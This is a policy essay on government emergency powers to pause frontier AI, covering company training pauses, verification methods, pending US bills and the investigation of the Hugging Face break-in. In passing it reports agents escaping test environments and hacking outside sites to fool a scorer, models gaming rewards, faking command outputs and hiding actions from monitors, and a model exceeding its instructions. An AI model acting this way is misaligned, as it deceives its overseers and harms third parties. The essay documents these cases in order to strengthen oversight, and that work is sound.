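| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, for several weeks | Lower-risk RL | A detector for attempts to escape or probe the training environment |

OpenAI's first response to the break-in went further than the two-week pause: it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then decided which workloads could resume one at a time, moving safety and alignment work into the new environments first. On 1 September it was still holding back some small experimental runs, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

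Customers would hardly have noticed the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on OpenAI's products continued. OpenAI said the security work had "incurred great cost", and experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the break-in alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is little for a company with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue. The delay to its research probably cost much more.

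Anthropic's pause concerned RL environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most RL had resumed by 31 August. Some high-risk environments were still on hold until a person could review them, and others until the detector was improved. The company had also frozen all changes to its environments for about a month in April while it rebuilt the software behind them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, including broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. The freeze was evidently useful because the company had been producing environments faster than it could check them.

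Besides stopping a training run, a developer can return to an earlier saved copy of the model. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model learned to game its rewards, and resumed from a copy saved before the problem appeared. A government might ask a company to do the same if a dangerous ability emerged late in a run, provided the company had kept earlier copies.

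These cases show that a developer can stop a large part of its training within days and start again without lasting damage to its business. They are weaker evidence about pausing after a capability jump, because the companies were mostly worried about agents escaping from their test environments. Better isolation can fix that problem, but there is no equivalent fix for a model that is too good at research.

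All of the pauses fell far short of a complete halt. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes both companies as having paused the parts of their work they couldn't trust, which is much less than campaigners for an AI pause want. OpenAI's September pause did not cover its next planned release, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI treated that model as a separate case. OpenAI cancelled the release because Astra was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions, but planned to keep training from the same base model.

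The first pause was also too short, or at least OpenAI did not fix everything it needed to during it. On 20 September, 23 days after the company restarted its largest run, a research model reached the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI had also left a few connections open for measurement, logging and authentication. When it later had teams of agents attack these services, the agents found flaws in "almost every one", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until it considers its safeguards adequate.

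Outsiders could hardly tell when the second pause began or ended. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents. A later statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, dates the restart to 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start around 20 September. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, so for about three weeks anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. Officials may have known more, but only if the company told them. When OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration (*OpenAI slows release of Astra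 model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Companies may also decide not to pause when a pause is most needed. Anthropic committed to stop training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it weakened that commitment in February. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks pacing should mean giving developers enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether they choose to or have to. Axios adds that nothing guarantees the companies will take that time.

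By November OpenAI had made some of this routine. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the two safety reviews it now requires, one before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before release. A government could build on these stages. For example, the company would easily understand an order to keep a model in the research stage for two weeks, because its staff already know who may approve a move to the next stage.

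### Obstacles and possible answers

Nobody can take back an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point similarly argues that AI in general runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that a government would have to find all of it before shutting it down. This objection seems right for a model that people have already downloaded, and officials would do better to spend the time repairing whatever the model can attack. The objection matters much less for a jump inside one company, where the new weights are still in a few data centres. A compute limit also only needs to cover large clusters, because a laptop can't run 500,000 agents.

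An order to an American developer to stop its computing jobs would cover much of its foreign compute, because its staff can stop jobs remotely even in a building rented from a foreign company in Norway or the Gulf. But the US government would need the host government's help to inspect the building or to stop a company that refused to comply. This is another reason to warn the host government early.

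Hospitals and banks may depend on the model that officials want to stop. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that work built around a model could break down overnight if it disappeared. Smaller organisations are more exposed because they tend to rely on a single model. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, so many of them would first learn during the emergency what happens when an agent stops halfway through a task. The people ITPro quotes sell security products, but their advice to keep a list of critical uses and an alternative model costs little to follow.

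The government can reduce this problem by choosing the right restriction. A ban on new training and internal research lets customers keep using the model they already have. If the public model itself is dangerous, the developer could switch customers back to the previous version, which most hospitals presumably found adequate a few months earlier. Complete closure would be necessary only if the older versions were dangerous too, and even then the developer could keep a restricted service running for a list of essential users drawn up beforehand.

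Many politicians think any pause would be unwise because of competition from rivals. Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, said in October that a global pause would be hard to enforce and that "China's not going to stop", according to MeriTalk. He and the Democrat Ted Lieu oppose slowing AI development and prefer to require a working shutdown mechanism, as Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would. President Trump has also ruled out "putting on brakes".

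How much ground a country would lose by pausing depends on how fast its rival is improving. If the rival's capability doubles every four months, it gains about 8% during a two-week pause, and a country that had just jumped far ahead would still be well ahead. If the rival is in a capability explosion of its own and doubles every 12 days, it more than doubles its capability in that time. The objection is therefore weak against a short pause by a clear leader, but strong when the race is close or nobody knows how far the rival has got. When the objection is strong, a government could shorten the pause or propose that both sides stop at once.

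Domestic competition is easier to handle because one order can cover every large developer. Without an order, companies might still hold back under certain conditions. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had the better model, should hold back its next large models until about the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. Such a bargain would be fragile because each company would have to judge for itself whether the other had caught up.

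A threshold that applies to each training run separately would also encourage companies to split their runs. The rule should therefore count all the compute that goes into a model, including later rounds of training, as California's definition does. It should also combine the compute used by companies under common ownership, and cloud companies should have to report very large customers. Tax authorities apply similar rules to groups of companies. These rules would work imperfectly, as tax rules do, but a frontier model needs so many chips that small evasions would hardly matter in a pause of a few weeks.

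### Building the ability to stop in advance

Most of these answers depend on preparation. The most ambitious proposal for it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects uncontrolled AI development to end in human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its technical governance team proposes that countries jointly build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI work on demand. The team wants governments to eventually use it for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until researchers could justify resuming, which the team thinks might take decades.

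MIRI's team argues that people who disagree about the Halt should still want the Off Switch, the ability to monitor and restrict AI projects, because it would also help against terrorism and instability between states. The team compares its plan with three alternatives: a national AI project led by the US government, light regulation much like today's, and a world in which states deter each other by threatening sabotage. It rates the risks of losing control, misuse and war as low under its own plan, and the risk of a bad permanent political order as medium. These ratings are the team's own judgement. The team concedes that the plan would be difficult to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy.

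The team also calls it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop AI development if it decides to. That judgement seems hasty. Whoever held the power to stop development could use it against a competitor or a political opponent, and governments would have to monitor large data centres worldwide to make it work. Such a system would be hard to dismantle once an agency's budget depended on it.

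A government that only wants to be able to impose a two-week limit at home needs much less. It could prepare:

- a register of large data centres, with a contact at each who answers at night;
- a draft order for each of the five restrictions, so that lawyers can argue about the wording beforehand;
- figures for each developer's normal use of chips, split between training, research and customers;
- a list of essential services that depend on particular models, with a substitute for each;
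- a yearly drill in which a developer stops one real workload while officials time it.

The drill need not take long. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes. If that works in practice, a company can stop a single run in about an hour. No outsider has shown how long it would take to stop all of a company's research agents.

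MIRI's research agenda leaves much of the engineering unresolved. It lists around 400 questions for other researchers, including which compute a government would have to monitor after a halt began and how to tell whether known chips were being used to violate it.

### Checking that a pause is real

Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the industry to coordinate its pace. Verifiability is the hardest of these requirements to meet with 2026 technology, and how hard it is depends on what would have to stop.

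Officials could verify a complete shutdown with an electricity meter. A partial pause is much harder to check because they can't use meter readings to distinguish training models from running them for customers.

| Method | What it can show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters and satellite images | Whether a site is busy or idle | In use, but cannot identify the work |
| Location checks on chips | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia had built optional software by December 2025 |
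| Inspectors with access to job records | What the company says each chip is doing | Feasible now, if the company or the law allows it |
| Repeating a sample of recorded work | Whether the records are true | Mostly at the research stage for large clusters |
| Chips that report or limit their own work | Whether a chip is doing forbidden work | Mostly proposals, and would not cover most chips already installed |

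The fourth method builds on an idea the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training. Inspectors would later repeat small parts of the training on hardware they trusted and compare the results with the snapshots. If the two matched, the company's account of the run would probably be accurate. The method suits training better than the work of agents, which depends on websites and tools that may have changed by the time inspectors try to repeat it.

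Inspectors could use job records to check compliance reasonably well before any new hardware exists. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a day during a pause and 1% of them break the order. If inspectors examine 300 jobs at random, the chance that they pick at least one forbidden job is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A small team could therefore do the work.

That figure assumes that the records are complete and that inspectors can recognise a forbidden job. Even an honest company's records may be incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both organisations that it had since fixed every flaw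 affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Companies could store agents' records so that nobody can alter them afterwards, as OpenAI's guidelines recommend. Inspectors could also compare the records with the hardware's capacity. A cluster of 100,000 chips supplies 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so if the listed jobs and idle time add up to only 2.2 million, the company would have to account for the other 200,000.

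All of this requires inspectors inside the company, which a government can arrange far more easily at home than abroad. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors read its leading developers' records of computing jobs, so a simultaneous pause by both countries would have to rely mostly on power use, satellite images and spying. These methods could confirm that both sides had switched off their largest data centres. If the pause stopped research but allowed services to customers to continue, each government would have to rely largely on the other's assurances.

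## Writing emergency law before the facts are known

A government needs a statute to order a pause or put inspectors inside a company, and the existing statutes are poorly suited to a capability jump. A legislature could pass a better one in advance, but legislators would have to describe an event that nobody has seen.

If an emergency law defines its trigger precisely, the real event may not match the definition, but a loose phrase such as "a serious danger from AI" lets officials act against almost any company they dislike. Members of Congress proposed several emergency powers over AI in 2026, but none had become law by early December.

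### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow down or shut off an AI model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers any model if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers any company that operates such a model, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates.

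Within 90 days of enactment, the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to write rules for these companies. Each would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down completely. Each would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. There are four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
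- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing".

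Before giving an order, the secretary must determine that a covered incident has occurred and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, though neither has to agree. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must then preserve the model's weights and logs, warn users and confirm that it has complied. CISA checks compliance by audit or inspection.

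CISA must also consider requiring companies to prepare graduated responses. Before shutting a model off, a company might slow it down, reduce its compute, disable one ability or move customers to an earlier version.

A company that defies an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. Even the higher penalty may be too low to deter a large developer. One with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could ignore the order and pay about 15% of its revenue in penalties. The Justice Department could also ask a court to enforce the order, and executives would find a court much harder to ignore.

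The orders have no end date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting them. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request counts as denied if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company also has 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The order stays in force in the meantime.

Two of the four triggers are also very broad. An agent that leaves a failed test out of its log has hidden an action from a monitoring system, and a customer-service bot that strays from its task is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. The secretary could order only a proportionate response to such minor incidents, but they would provide a lawful reason to open a case against nearly any large developer.

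Yet the bill gives no power to act on a danger that has not materialised. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill itself that ability is not enough for an order.

### Two test cases

The Hugging Face break-in drew much attention to the bill but probably did not shape its wording. Lieu's copy of the text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The incident is therefore a fair test of a bill its drafters wrote without knowing the facts.

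The bill's wording leaves it unclear whether it would have applied. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the attackers ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models together with a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI could argue that the bill did not cover the unreleased model because it had no outside users and no revenue. The department could answer that OpenAI already qualified because of its other products, and that the unreleased model only had to pass the $100 million compute test.

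OpenAI would have a better argument that the bill's testing exemption covers the incident. It said the incident happened during an internal evaluation, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only events outside structured testing. The department could reply that the test ended when the agents left OpenAI's systems, since Hugging Face had never agreed to take part. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would surely rely on that phrase. Congress could settle the question by ending the exemption once a model affects a computer whose owner has not consented to the test.

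Even if the department won both arguments, OpenAI would have had as long to report as under California's 15-day rule.

A silent jump inside a company is an easier case. Suppose a developer's internal model starts doing the work of thousands of researchers. It pursues the goal its developer intended, follows every instruction, hides nothing and has not resisted a shutdown, and nobody is hurt. The company would not have to report anything, and even if it announced the breakthrough, the secretary could not give an order.

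The bill would not cover a laboratory that relied on investors' money and sold nothing. CISA could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and models every year. But CISA could not add capability jumps to the list of incidents. The bill's text gives it no power to decide which incidents count, although Roll Call reports that it would have that power.

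### Triggers in the other bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 U.S. House bill sponsored mainly by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the government act on a forecast. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its emergency powers require an "imminent catastrophic risk". The possible harm must meet the same minimum as in Illinois's law, over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in one incident, and must come from a model that gives help with weapons that isn't publicly available, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

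According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days, though the secretary could renew it with a new finding. Each order would have to set out the conditions for lifting it.

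This suits a silent jump much better than the Kill Switch Act does. If a new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the secretary could act before anyone tried. A jump in research speed would be harder to cover, because the secretary would have to explain how faster research would soon lead to mass harm in one incident. The company could answer that its model had never evaded anyone's control.

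The FRONTIER Act also has the better warning system. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including loss of control and the theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt. The Act exempts tests only from its clause on deception, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The largest developers would have to give a licensed outside organisation access to their records, and that organisation would refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours.

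If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the outside reviews might not become compulsory until the second half of 2028. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to comply after the first suitable organisation received its licence.

Another clause would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop a president from improvising with older statutes such as the Defense Production Act. But if the definition did not cover the actual emergency, a company would argue that Congress had ruled out the alternatives too.

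*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar, would impose prohibitions without waiting for an emergency. Sanders announced it on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. It would permanently ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An individual could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

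Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that the pause applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It might prevent a jump that needed a large new training run. It might also stop a company from putting ten times as many existing agents to work on research, depending on what counts as "development". The permanent ban is even vaguer, because people already disagree about whether the best models of 2026 match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and a 20-year sentence should not depend on that disagreement.

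| Proposal | What activates the power | Would it cover a silent jump? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | An incident that has already happened | No | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Probably in biology or hacking, doubtful in research speed | In two House committees, with a revision promised |
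| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | Enactment, for models above 10²⁵ operations | Yes if it needed a large new training run | In committee in both houses |
| SAFE AI Act | A "serious and immediate danger" | Depends on who interprets the phrase | Outline only |

The SAFE AI Act's outline appeared on 19 November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that "serious and immediate danger" requires a judgement, and that the outline does not specify what evidence would be enough. It makes the same objection to California's official recommendations, which propose a power to order shutdowns in an emergency. These recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, so they come closest to addressing an intelligence explosion directly.

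Two bills share the name AI Emergency Button Act. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one, and eight days later Republican Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced the other, according to ITPro. Kean said it was essential for humans to remain in control of complex AI systems. Nearly everyone agrees with that, but officials would still need to know what conditions would allow them to use emergency powers.

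Some narrower bills could improve the evidence behind an order. Kyler's *Legislation to control AI is promising* lists the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST set standards for tracking and controlling agents, and a bill by Moran that would make developers report security incidents to the Commerce Department. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz are negotiating a broader framework.

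Any bill that does not pass by 3 January expires at the end of this Congress and must be reintroduced. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could still pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the new Congress. His chances may improve in January, when he joins the Democratic leadership and his party takes control of both houses. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stricter rules, but she had not released the text by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. President Trump could veto any of these bills.

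### Choosing a trigger

A fixed compute threshold is the easiest trigger to apply because a company can calculate its training compute and a court can check the sum. But any such threshold becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient. A model just as dangerous as those the FRONTIER Act covers could eventually be trained with too little compute to fall under the Act.

The obvious solution is to let an agency update the threshold. The FRONTIER Act lets an agency raise it but not lower it, and a change takes at least 180 days to come into force. The sponsors evidently wanted to spare smaller companies as compute gets cheaper. In an intelligence explosion, the threshold would need to fall quickly. An agency free to lower it might extend the law to businesses that Congress never meant to regulate. To limit that risk, the law could make a lower threshold expire after a few months unless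 Congress approved it.

Numbers in a bill can also be misprinted. The introduced text of the FRONTIER Act gives its threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. Trahan's summary makes the intention clear, and a court would almost certainly correct the error, but a company that wanted to delay an order might still raise it.

General standards can cover events that nobody predicted. One example is the American bank rescue law of October 2008. The Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion, mainly to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. The law also let it buy any other financial instrument if this was necessary for financial stability, provided it consulted the chairman of the Federal Reserve and told Congress in writing. Eleven days after the law passed, the Treasury announced that it would buy $250 billion of shares from the banks. If the law had covered only mortgage assets,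 the Treasury would have had to ask Congress for new authority in the middle of the panic.

The same flexibility let the president spend the money on something Congress had not agreed to fund. In December 2008 a bill to rescue the car makers failed in the Senate. Eight days later President Bush lent General Motors and Chrysler $17.4 billion from the bank fund. The loans may well have been good policy, but they show how broadly a government can interpret a general standard within three months of its becoming law.

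Lawmakers can make a false pretext for using emergency powers harder to sustain by requiring an expert panel to find that the standard has been met. But a panel may hesitate when the evidence is thin. The World Health Organization's emergency committee on covid met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree whether the outbreak was an international emergency. It met again a week later and agreed that it was. A panel on AI would also face conflicts of interest, because many of the best-qualified members work for the developers or own shares in them.

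### Powers that wait and powers that end

A standby power takes effect only when its trigger is met, so the legislature can debate it calmly beforehand. In 2020 Britain had something close to this, a draft bill for an influenza pandemic that officials had written after an exercise in 2016. They adapted it for covid, and Parliament passed the result, the Coronavirus Act, in six days that March. Officials could not have written its roughly 300 pages from scratch in that time.

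The draft was most useful for the problems its writers had expected, such as bringing retired nurses back to work and registering large numbers of deaths. They had not planned for closing most of the country. Ministers imposed the lockdown in England under a 1984 public health act, which had broader wording. The furlough scheme, which paid the wages of millions of idle workers, relied on a one-sentence clause that let the Treasury give the tax authority new functions. A prepared AI law would probably also need detailed procedures for the expected tasks and one or two general powers for the rest.

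The speed also caused problems. The act gave police powers over people who might be infectious, and officers confused these with the lockdown rules. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 cases charged under the act and found that police had charged all of them wrongly. An inspector applying an unfamiliar AI law to an unfamiliar data centre could easily make the same kind of mistake.

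Standby powers can also outlive their purpose. Michigan passed a law in 1945, two years after a deadly riot in Detroit, that let the governor declare an emergency with no time limit. In 2020 Governor Gretchen Whitmer used it for covid after the legislature refused to extend the emergency she had declared under a newer law, which allowed her only 28 days. The state's supreme court struck down the 1945 law that October, and within days the health department reissued many of her restrictions under another statute. The legislature repealed the 1945 law in 2021.

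Pennsylvania's governor could declare a disaster for 90 days and renew it as often as he liked. In May 2021 the state's voters went further, amending the constitution to cut the limit to 21 days unless the legislature votes for more. These cases matter to people who want strong emergency powers over AI, because a power without limits may not last beyond its first use.

Sunset clauses are the usual limit on emergency powers. Most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers ended after two years. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes an AI evaluation programme that would last seven years unless renewed. A sunset clause risks letting a law lapse at the wrong moment, as the Defense Production Act did for several weeks in 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, proposed by Sanders, would do the opposite, stopping data centre construction until Congress passed another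 law to protect the public from AI. If Congress could not agree on that law, the moratorium would continue indefinitely.

Under legislative ratification, an emergency power lapses unless elected members vote to keep it. This works badly when members have no real choice. The House of Commons could vote every six months on whether to continue the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers, but it had to keep or reject them all together. In September 2020 members kept them by 330 votes to 24. A vote on AI emergency powers would be more meaningful if members could, for example, end the limits on training while keeping the government's access to the model.

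### Courts and compensation

The Treasury's first draft of the bank rescue would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. Congress restored review but mostly stopped judges from blocking purchases while a case was pending. That is a reasonable compromise for an emergency because the government can act immediately but must still defend its decisions in court later.

The Kill Switch Act follows the same pattern but leaves the company to start the case and does not specify who has to prove what. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to justify the order at a fast hearing, which is fairer because the government would hold the test results and intelligence behind the order. Judges would still struggle with secret evidence about an unfamiliar model, and many would defer to the officials. An order that lasted only two weeks might also expire before a judge ruled on it.

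Compensating developers for emergency orders gives officials a reason to consider what an order will cost. It also makes developers more willing to report a jump in capability, since they know the government will pay if the alarm proves false. None of the main bills appears to offer compensation. Deciding which losses to cover is difficult. Losses from idle chips and broken contracts can be priced, but a developer that claimed to have lost its lead in the AI race could ask for hundreds of billions of dollars, and officials who feared such a claim might wait too long to act. The government could avoid most of this problem by paying only direct costs, and only when an order was unjustified.

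### How tight the limits should be

Frazier (2026) warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that fear of AI catastrophe could make emergency powers normal before any emergency has happened. This concern applies especially to a capability jump, because the point of acting early is to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet, and an official could always claim that disaster was imminent. Time limits, written findings, a burden of proof on the government and votes in Congress would make that claim harder to abuse.

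The objection to such limits is that they may delay action until it is too late. For example, two weeks of hearings before an order took effect would be far too long in the fast scenario discussed earlier.

An incident in June 2026 supports both sides. The Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them, Fable 5. A broad power let the government act on a dangerous ability before it caused a disaster. But according to Roll Call, the order restricted only foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month.

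The two positions are easier to reconcile if the limits depend on how much harm an order would cause. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *B* the harm an order would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm the order itself would cause. The order is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than *C*. In the earlier illustration, a first alarm was right about 27% of the time, so an order at that stage would have to prevent more than about 3.7 times as much harm as it caused. After an independent second check, the chance rose to 87%, and the order would have to prevent only about 1.15 times as much.

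The law could therefore let officials issue a brief order that imposes little burden even when the evidence is weak, and require much better evidence for a more burdensome one. Frazier's concern would then apply most strongly when officials try to extend a brief order by renewing it, so the law should make such renewals difficult.

### A model clause

The clause below combines these tools. "The Director" is the head of CAISSI, the federal AI testing centre.

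1. If one credible assessment finds a capability jump, the Director may order a developer to preserve its records, secure the model's weights, admit government testers and keep its research compute at or below the previous month's average. The order ends after 7 days. The Director may not repeat it on the same evidence.
2. The Director may extend the order to 30 days, and may pause a training run or the internal use of a model, if a second assessment by different people using different data agrees. The Director must also find in writing that waiting would seriously endanger life, essential services or national security.
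3. A "capability jump" is a change within 90 days that takes a model past a published danger threshold in hacking, biology or another listed field, or that at least doubles the developer's rate of research progress. The Director may add a field to the list for 60 days. Only Congress may keep it there.
4. An order lasts beyond 30 days only if both houses of Congress vote to continue it. They may continue part of it.
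5. The developer may challenge the order in court at once. The Director must justify it, and it stays in force until the court rules. The court must rule within 10 days.
6. If the Director lacked reasonable grounds, the government pays the developer's direct costs but not its lost profits.
7. This section expires after three years unless Congress renews it.

The clause would cover a silent jump in research speed, which the Kill Switch Act would not. The clause would cover the Hugging Face break-in only if the agents' hacking ability had also crossed a threshold, so Congress would still need a separate power for accidents.

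Its definition of a jump is the weakest part. The data on the rate of research progress would come mostly from the developer's own records. A company that had just had a poor quarter could double its rate without endangering anyone, while a faster company might spread its gains over 100 days and stay outside the 90-day window. The published thresholds could also be too high, especially if developers helped to set them.

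The second assessment might also be less independent than it looked, since the few people able to judge an advanced model tend to know each other and use the same tests. And the Director could apply the clause honestly to each company examined but examine only those the White House disliked.

The 30-day limit is risky because a divided or absent Congress might fail to extend the order, which would then lapse, perhaps just as testers confirmed the danger. Letting the order continue until Congress voted to end it would prevent this. But the president could veto that vote, and an order meant for one month could last for years.

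## Investigation, access to the model and resuming work

Once a developer has obeyed the first orders, officials have a few weeks to find out what happened and decide who may use the model and when normal work may resume. The model clause above would give them 30 days before they needed a vote in Congress. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in took about that long and left out several things a legislature would want to know.

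### What the Hugging Face investigators could see

OpenAI investigated its own agents with help from the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, 37 days after tracing the attack on Hugging Face to its agents. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

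*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the outside team's terms in detail. The three investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days on its premises over three visits. The agreement limited them to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the origins of the behaviour in training, and the company's planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they believe the report notes every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

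OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They found it for only 3 of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set, which covered a little over 90%. Government investigators should run the same check, because a company can leave out important records without meaning to.

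The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had encrypted it and cut off access even for its own researchers. This was sensible security, but it ruled out the obvious experiment of giving the agents similar tasks under different conditions to see whether they still cheated. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a harmful act alone does not show that a model meant harm, and that closer study has often found an innocent explanation. An order to secure a model's weights should therefore let investigators run the model on an isolated machine.

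The team also had far too much to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens. It relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another described a malicious code submission without making clear that it was malicious. The team did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A government could reduce this problem by using models from at least two developers.

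Agents had also faked some of the evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false results from computer commands, although the cases the team found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that stored it, so the investigators could not rule out tampering there either. If a jump involves capable agents, one of the first steps officials take should be to have the records copied to a place the agents cannot reach.

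Even so, the team established fairly well that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds a likely cause. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the outside team had no mandate to check this.

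The human decisions remain harder to explain. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that responders linked suspicious network activity to the same test on 27 June, and that on-call staff advised against stopping it because they saw no need. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the company's report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or the employees. To learn why the test continued, an investigator would have to interview the people on call that night, but the outside team's agreement did not cover OpenAI's investigation process.

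### An accident board for AI

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents whether or not the airline or manufacturer wants it to.

| | Hugging Face, 2026 | American air accident |
|---|---|---|
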